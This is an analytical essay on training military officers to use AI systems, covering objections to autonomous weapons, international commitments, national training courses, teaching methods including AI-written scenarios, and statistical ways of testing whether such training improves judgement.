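Many critics think nobody should delegate killing to a machine, even with this training. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants them banned, The Straits Times reports. Christof Heyns, as a UN human rights investigator, argued against them on grounds of dignity. A person deciding whether to kill can recognise the victim as a human being and hold back, whereas a machine only applies a rule to a pattern. Training the officer who launched the machine would not help, because the officer never considers the individual victim.

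Other objections are about reliability. Anthropic, whose AI tools the Pentagon has used on its classified networks, refused to allow them in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive said the technology was not yet reliable enough. Improvements in the machines would weaken that objection but not Heyns's.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers often fail to show the recognition that Heyns values. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than people do, because they do not panic or seek revenge and do not have to shoot first to protect themselves. Defenders add that a shell or a bomb does not consider its victims either. They also ask why, if an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians, the people who would otherwise have died should prefer a human decision.

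The comparison with shells is weaker than it looks, because whoever aimed the gun chose a place and can explain why. But the same is true of an officer who limits the drones by the river to one empty road for three hours. Much therefore depends on how widely an officer delegates and whether the targets are people. In 2021 the Red Cross committee took a middle position, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and for strict limits on the rest, including on their targets, area and duration. Governments would still have to agree on what to ban, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have no agreed definition of these weapons.

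Training can address most objections to a weapon that intercepts missiles, because they concern mistakes and who is responsible for them, but not the objection that using a machine to hunt people violates their dignity. The American armed forces recognise conscientious objection only to war in any form, so an officer who objects to a particular weapon can argue against it, ask for other duties or try to resign, but has no general right to refuse a lawful order to use it.

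## What armed forces teach, by what methods, and how it is tested

An officer who has to use such a weapon on orders, and answer for the result, has a strong claim to proper training first.

### What states have promised

Many governments have accepted that claim, in cautious wording. Under the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023, states should train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use. The training should enable them to understand what the systems can and cannot do, make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The 315th Airlift Wing of the US Air Force Reserve reported a State Department count of 47 endorsing states.

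The clause covers a colonel who approves the use of a system without operating it, and decision-support systems as well as weapons. It is broader on both points than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, under which the services must certify only operators. But it doesn't specify training hours or a test, and it doesn't mention the officer who wrongly ignores a machine. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* notes that the declaration isn't legally binding. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and each state decides what is appropriate.

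In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has produced a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). The *Rolling text* says that states should train operators and the chain of command above them, and should take measures to prevent automation bias as far as possible. States "must" ensure that individuals are accountable for how they use these weapons, but they only "should" provide the training. If the draft became law in this form, a state would have to hold officers accountable for their use of these weapons even if it had not trained them.

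The draft covers only autonomous weapons, so it would not have helped the staff who put the school at Minab on their target list.

Even this wording is provisional, because the experts agreed that no part of the text is settled until all of it is. In November 2026 the states in the talks gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts can still recommend a binding protocol. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, but the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few states can block a decision.

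### What the courses contain

The US Marine Corps offers the clearest example of a course for all troops. In May 2026 it ordered all active-duty Marines and reservists to complete a Basic AI Course by the end of the year. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates ‘Basic AI’ training course for all troops* (2026) describes a one-time online course that takes about 45 minutes. New Marines have a year after entry-level training to complete it. The course explains key concepts and uses, such as how AI can support decisions, and links to GenAI.mil and commercial language models. The Corps describes its aim as "awareness rather than technical expertise". The wider programme includes ethical use of AI among its goals, but DefenseScoop doesn't mention any practice in checking AI recommendations, or any teaching on the law or on delegating to a machine.

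Forty-five minutes is a defensible length for a force of about 200,000 people, most of whom will never nominate a target. Every extra 15 minutes would take about 50,000 working hours. But a lance corporal who drafts emails with a chatbot takes the same course as a major who runs a targeting cell. The Corps planned intermediate and advanced courses for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and those will have to teach what the major needs. Until then, the short course may produce beginners who trust AI too much, a risk suggested by the nine-country survey. Nobody seems to have checked whether it has this effect on Marines.

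The Pentagon's AI education strategy of 2020 tried to avoid the problem by sorting learners according to their jobs. It had six groups:

- senior leaders who make policy ("Lead AI")
- people who acquire systems and steer programmes ("Drive AI")
- engineers and researchers who build them ("Create AI")
- technicians who install and support them ("Embed AI")
- project managers who represent users' needs during development ("Facilitate AI")
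- end users ("Employ AI").

This was mainly a plan for a technical workforce. It included responsible use of AI among the skills to teach, but left policy and ethics largely to the senior leaders. It was not a syllabus for judging a single recommendation, applying the law of targeting or setting limits on a drone. The six groups also don't match the jobs on a military staff well. A major who chooses the confidence score at which a building enters the target list counts as an end user, although that choice is much closer to policy.

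West Point has far more time and spreads the material over a four-year degree. Its core courses include computing, philosophy with the ethics of war, and constitutional and military law, and the academy also teaches human–machine teaming. These courses cover moral reasoning and law well and give cadets the technical background to check a machine's advice. However, separate departments teach them, so a cadet can pass them all without doing a single exercise that combines checking a machine's proposal, judging whether it is lawful and deciding whether to act on it. In late 2025, the Army announced a career field for officers who want to specialise in AI. These specialists can explain to commanders what a system's score means, but commanders still need to be trained to ask for that explanation.

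Each of the 17 organisations under the UK Ministry of Defence has named a senior officer for responsible AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that over half of them have introduced AI ethics guidance and training. Only four of the 17 are armed services or operational commands, and the rest include the Oil and Pipeline Agency and a steelmaker, Sheffield Forgemasters, so the ministry could have reached "over half" without any of those four. The figure also combines guidance with training. It is evidence that British defence takes AI ethics seriously as a management matter, but weak evidence about what a captain in a targeting cell has practised. The ministry favours putting responsible-AI officers inside units, modelled on flight-safety officers, to pass on guidance and report incidents, which could reach that captain.

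Japan, Australia and NATO have published principles more readily than syllabuses. Japan's defence ministry issued its first basic policy on AI in 2024, which treats AI as a support for human judgement. In 2025 it issued guidelines for developing AI-equipped weapons, which cover law and human control, but mostly as problems for developers. Australia told the UN talks in 2019 that it controls weapons through measures from design to after-action review, including training and certification. The statement covers law and delegation in outline. In Australia, military ethics is a university course, and fewer than half of the trainee officers who watched the labelled video had completed it.

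NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, accountability and the ability to switch a system off, but its members train most of their own officers. In 2025 the alliance bought a version of Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters, so officers trained on different national courses will use the same system. A British major may wrongly assume that the Dutch captain beside her learned to question a confidence score.

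### Training cuts and the push for speed

In September 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the American services to cut mandatory training. *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), requires training to be "directly linked to warfighting" or face being consolidated, held less often or abolished. The topics he listed were records management, cybersecurity, the handling of sensitive unclassified information, privacy and human trafficking. He did not list the law of war, ethics or AI, so the order does not itself cut the training officers need to work with AI systems. Such training should also meet the order's test, since decisions about what to bomb are directly linked to warfighting.

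The cut to privacy training is relevant to AI because Hegseth removed Privacy Act training from the list of subjects common to all the services, and about eight months later the president's June 2026 memorandum made commanders accountable for privacy when they use AI.

The order also encourages tests that let people skip refresher courses. This could improve training for work with AI if the tests make officers judge recommendations, some of which are wrong. If a test only asked what "automation bias" means, officers who know the term but still make the error could skip the course.

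In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told the force that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that don't quite do what people intend. The strategy gave every part of the department 60 days to submit plans for hiring and developing AI talent. It contains no order to train officers in ethics or judgement, but two of its other orders will affect that training a good deal.

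One goal is for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. An officer who has spent three months learning where a model goes wrong may then have to work with a different one, and the level of trust that suited the old model could be wrong for the new one. Each update would need a short note on what has changed, and a unit could keep 50 cases of its own, with known answers, to test every new version.

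Under the other order, exercises that make no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. This could help training more than any course, because it gives staffs a reason to practise with these systems, but the benefit depends on what the exercises reward. If umpires score only how quickly a staff moves from detection to strike, officers will practise acting on the systems' output without checking it.

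The Navy department weighs the risks the same way. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes the department's new strategy, in which AI literacy is one of six goals and the main measure is the average time from capturing new data to producing a military effect. Daily users of GenAI.mil rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, but these figures don't measure how many users would catch a false sentence in a summary.

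Oversight has not grown nearly as fast. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. The 2022 plan for responsible AI contains 64 tasks, of which 29 were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where the department's organisations were supposed to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The responsible-AI division helps to manage education on the principles, but officials said they were unlikely to fill its vacant posts. The department accepted the auditors' recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

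Even with more staff, the division would still need to decide what to teach. According to GAO, the 2022 plan presents responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by overcoming hesitancy. That is a sensible aim where officers reject good systems, but a course designed to raise trust will also raise trust in bad systems unless it teaches officers to tell the difference.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

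The case for adopting military AI quickly is stronger than its slogans suggest. An army that fields a good missile-warning system two years late will lose people the system would have saved, and no inquiry will identify them. Rivals are already pursuing military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University found Chinese procurement requests for AI in uncrewed vehicles, ship tracking and target acquisition, The Decoder reports. People also learn a tool mainly by using it, and a course that takes two years to approve will describe software nobody uses any more.

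Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". He thinks testing and training show users where a system works, so a force can use it with more confidence. Service members also need to recognise when they should not delegate a decision to a machine. Three Democratic senators wrote to the administration in September that adoption might be moving faster than governance.

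Much of the disagreement depends on how soon a force finds out about its mistakes. The Department of War wants feedback from operators "within days not years" and treats failure as a way to learn faster. That works when the user notices the failure, as with an app that crashes, but it works badly when nobody investigates a wrong target or when a warning goes astray, as the Patriot test results and the analyst's note about the Minab school did. If mistakes stay hidden, fielding a system faster only produces more of them, without teaching the people who were meant to learn from them.

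In some cases the two sides needn't disagree. A Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Even if an officer spent eight hours checking the plan, the job would take about a twentieth of the old time. The dispute is about tasks where checking takes most of the time, such as when someone has to watch a building all afternoon.

### Ways of teaching

Most ethics teaching uses discussed cases. They cost little and are good for teaching one part of judgement, which is noticing something and saying why it matters. Their weakness is hindsight. Students already know that the aircraft over the Gulf was an airliner, so they assume they would have checked the altitude readout. An instructor can reduce this effect by releasing information in the order the crew received it and making students commit to a decision before they learn the outcome. Famous cases are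 usually known because they ended in disaster, and a course that uses only cases in which the machine was wrong will teach students to reject machines. The course also needs cases in which the system was right and someone who confidently doubted it got people killed.

Simulations with planted errors give trainees practice in checking, provided that the errors vary. It is harder to decide how often to plant them. Suppose a real system makes one mistake in 500 recommendations and a trainee judges 100 in a day. At that rate, a trainee has about an 82 per cent chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of seeing no mistakes, so most trainees would learn that checking is pointless. If instructors plant ten errors instead, trainees get practice but overestimate how often the system fails. Instructors should probably plant many errors, then tell trainees the true rate and remind them that working with the real system will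 feel quite different from the exercise.

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage, so that screeners see threats often enough to stay alert and supervisors learn how many they miss. A targeting cell could insert false target nominations into its ordinary work in the same way. Someone might strike a planted target, so the software would have to withdraw each one automatically before it reached anyone who could approve an attack. A cautious commander might reasonably limit the practice to exercises.

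Wargames test officers' judgement when other people are involved. A lieutenant who catches every planted error alone at a desk may say nothing when a colonel has already endorsed the machine's plan, and only an exercise that includes a colonel will reveal this. But a two-day wargame may contain just three or four important decisions, which is too few to measure anyone's error rate, and the umpire's rulings affect how those decisions turn out. Wargames are useful for finding where a staff's procedures fail, for example when nobody has time to listen to someone who challenges the plan.

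Armed forces also use fiction. The writers P. W. Singer and August Cole have promoted research-based short stories as a way to make officers think about technology that doesn't exist yet. A story can show what an officer who has stopped checking is thinking, which no doctrine manual does. But the author decides how the machine behaves, so a vivid story about a drone that turns on its operators could make readers distrust real drones too much, and one about a brilliant drone could make them trust real drones too much. The Texas workshop on a fictional strike partly avoided this problem by having people from different professions argue about the story instead of just reading it.

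Another method, which psychologists call cross-training, is to teach people the jobs of those they depend on. In a 1996 experiment by Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, pairs of students who had learned each other's tasks in a flight simulator worked together better and performed better. In a 2013 study by Nikolaidis and Shah, people who swapped roles with a robot during training later coordinated with it more smoothly than people who had trained it by rating its actions.

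For officers, the equivalent might be to spend a day labelling drone images for a detector and choosing the score at which it raises a flag. Officers who have argued over whether a blurred shape is a lorry or a launcher, and seen that the final label doesn't show their disagreement, should find it harder to read "hostile, 95%" as a fact. The experiments don't prove this, since they measured coordination, not scepticism. Officers who understand a system well may even trust it too much.

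### Scenarios written by AI

Language models can now write exercises, play the subordinates and criticise cadets' decisions all at once, so they can give each cadet far more practice than one instructor could. The quality of this practice is disputed. At Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service, officer cadets on a military ethics course spent a semester using "Major Plato", a language-model simulation in which they lead a unit through hard decisions. The model adapts the story to each choice and plays a staff of subordinates, not all of whom are as helpful as they seem.

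According to *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education*, cadets often worked out which answers the system seemed to favour and gave those. They were quick to use stock phrases such as "proportionality" that did not fit the situation, repeated the wording of the instructions in their justifications, and kept choosing "safe" options that made little military sense. Their decisions looked right, and the weak reasoning behind them became clear only when an instructor questioned them afterwards. Some treated autonomous machines as a way to protect their own troops with no drawbacks, and paid little attention to the added risk to civilians.

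Other cadets did improve. Their justifications became more thorough, and several referred to the simulation when explaining decisions in later field exercises. The study had no comparison group, so an ordinary course might have produced the same progress. Its analysis also drew partly on conclusions derived by AI, which is questionable in research on how AI influences judgement.

The article's central claim is that such a simulation is never neutral, because it selects which moral questions come up. In ordinary use the model picked the ethical focus itself, from the mission and the course textbook. If it never raises the town's water supply, the cadet gets no practice in thinking of it. An instructor who writes a case also selects its questions and has favourites, but colleagues can read the case and object. The model's cases are harder to review in this way, because it writes a new one for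 every cadet and may change at the next software update.

The proposed remedies are sensible and mostly inexpensive. The university would log what the model does and what changes between versions, and a small board would approve types of scenario. Instructors would mark cadets on their reasons, not on whether the AI's feedback was favourable, and would still have the final say in the discussion afterwards. It would be better still if the marker had never seen the model's comments. However, these discussions take up instructors' time, which the AI was supposed to save.

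### Whether ethics training changes conduct

Few studies have examined whether better reasoning in the classroom changes how soldiers behave in the field. The best known comes from Iraq, where only 47 per cent of soldiers in a 2006 Army survey agreed that non-combatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect. *Effectiveness of Battlefield-Ethics Training during Combat Deployment* (*The Lancet*, 2011), by Christopher Warner, George Appenzeller and colleagues, later assessed a training programme for an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

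The brigade was halfway through a 15-month deployment. Between December 2007 and January 2008, its leaders showed their soldiers film clips of ethical problems and led discussions of them. The researchers compared anonymous surveys from two random samples, one taken before the training and one three months after it.

| Soldiers who reported | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
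| Unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Being willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

These changes are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the whole brigade took the training, so there was no untrained group to compare it with. Conduct might have improved anyway if the fighting eased between the surveys, which is a serious concern because the amount of combat a soldier had seen was the strongest predictor of misconduct. The soldiers also reported their own conduct. After their own officers led a discussion about wrecking people's houses, some may have become less willing to admit doing it, even anonymously.

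The study is still the best reason to think that ethics training can affect what soldiers do in a war. A Swiss study by Seiler, Fischer and Voegtli, also from 2011, had a comparison group but measured officers' skill at analysing moral problems rather than their conduct. Officers who took a one-week course in moral decision-making became better at this than those who did not.

Neither study involved AI. The soldiers in Iraq learned to restrain themselves and each other, whereas an officer with a ranked target list may have no hostile impulse to restrain and may just fail to notice the school. The most transferable part of the Iraq training may be that soldiers learned what would not be tolerated from the leaders who would later give them orders. A Marine who clicks through a course alone does not hear this from a commander. This is a guess, because the researchers did not test the films and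 the leaders separately.

### Counting both kinds of error

To test whether a course helps officers judge AI advice better, instructors need to give them recommendations that the instructors already know to be right or wrong. Armed forces can easily count who completed the course, and they can ask students whether they feel more confident, but neither measure shows whether their judgement has improved.

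How often a trainee follows wrong advice from an AI system is a misleading measure on its own, although it is the most natural one. Suppose the system labels 100 pictures of vehicles as hostile or harmless and is right about 80 of them. Rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer, so a trainee who always rejected it would never follow wrong advice but would misjudge 80 of the pictures.

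| Trainee | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Checks each picture | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The trainee who rejects all advice never follows wrong advice, so he ranks first on that measure, and the trainee who checks the advice ranks second. But the trainee who rejects everything makes far more mistakes in total than either of the other two. An instructor judged on the first column could bring the count to zero by making the class too afraid to accept any advice.

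Total mistakes is a fair measure only if both kinds are equally bad. If following wrong advice is *w* times as bad as rejecting right advice, the trainee who checks gets a penalty of 4*w* + 8, and the one who rejects everything gets 80 whatever the value of *w*. The penalties are equal when *w* is 18, so a commander who thinks a wrongful strike is more than 18 times as bad as a missed target should prefer the trainee who rejects everything. That would be a good argument for switching the system off, since this trainee could give the same answers without understanding the pictures at all. The armed force should set *w* before the test, or people will choose the value that makes the course look best.

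A subtler mistake is to confuse caution with skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed partly from work on radar operators, separates the two. Its measure of skill is

*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A trainee who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a *d*′ of zero, however cautious they are.

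Suppose that officers accept 84 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice before a course, and 69 per cent and 31 per cent after it. They now follow wrong advice over a third less often, but *d*′ is still 1.0 (1.0 − 0 before the course, 0.5 − (−0.5) after it), so they have become more suspicious of all advice and no better at telling good advice from bad. On the test of 100 pictures, their total mistakes would rise from about 23 to 31.

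The test should also record each trainee's answer before the advice appears, to separate those who took good advice from those who already knew the answer.

Omission errors need their own part of the test. An instructor could show the trainee 200 pictures that the detector has not flagged, ten of which contain a launcher it missed, and count how many of the ten the trainee reports. The instructor also has to count false alarms, because otherwise a trainee who reported all 200 pictures would get full marks.

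### Time pressure, memory and a fair comparison

An officer who judges 90 per cent of recommendations correctly with two minutes for each may manage only 60 per cent with 20 seconds. Testing officers at both speeds would show whether training helps only when they have time to use it. It would also show the commander how many recommendations an hour the cell can check effectively. Adding a second task, such as answering radio calls, would make the test more like a real watch.

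Researchers usually test people on the day they learn, before they have had time to forget the instructor's warning. In 1998 Arthur and colleagues combined the results of many studies of skills that people had stopped practising. The loss grew with time, and it was worse for mental tasks and for tasks that demand accuracy than for physical ones. Checking an AI system's recommendation is a mental task that demands accuracy, so a one-off course seems unlikely to have a lasting effect. Schools should test officers again after three and six months with new cases, without announcing which part of the exercise is the test. If scores have dropped by the third month, officers need refresher training more than once a year.

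Instructors can also test moral reasoning, legal judgement and delegation, though answers are harder to mark as simply right or wrong. They could give an officer two versions of a case that differ in one fact, such as whether families are sheltering next door, and see whether the officer's decision or precautions change. For delegation, they could assess the area, hours and stopping conditions an officer sets before launching a drone, then run the simulation to see what those limits would have allowed. Two instructors should mark each answer separately. If they often disagree, the marks depend mostly on who gave them.

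Showing that a course caused an improvement requires a comparison with officers who haven't taken it. Officers should be assigned at random to take the course first or later, because volunteers are probably keener and better to begin with. Suppose a good course cuts the share of officers who follow a planted wrong recommendation from 40 to 25 per cent. If each officer meets only one such error, to keep errors realistically rare, a trial needs about 150 officers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which is a large but manageable number.

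Officers on the same staff influence each other, so it would be better to assign whole staffs to groups at random, although this requires more officers. With ten officers to a staff and moderately similar results within each staff, each of the two groups would need about 290 officers, or 29 staffs. An armed force could assemble 58 staffs, which no university could do. Since it can't train them all in the same month anyway, it loses little by choosing the order at random. The Marine Corps could do this with its new intermediate course.
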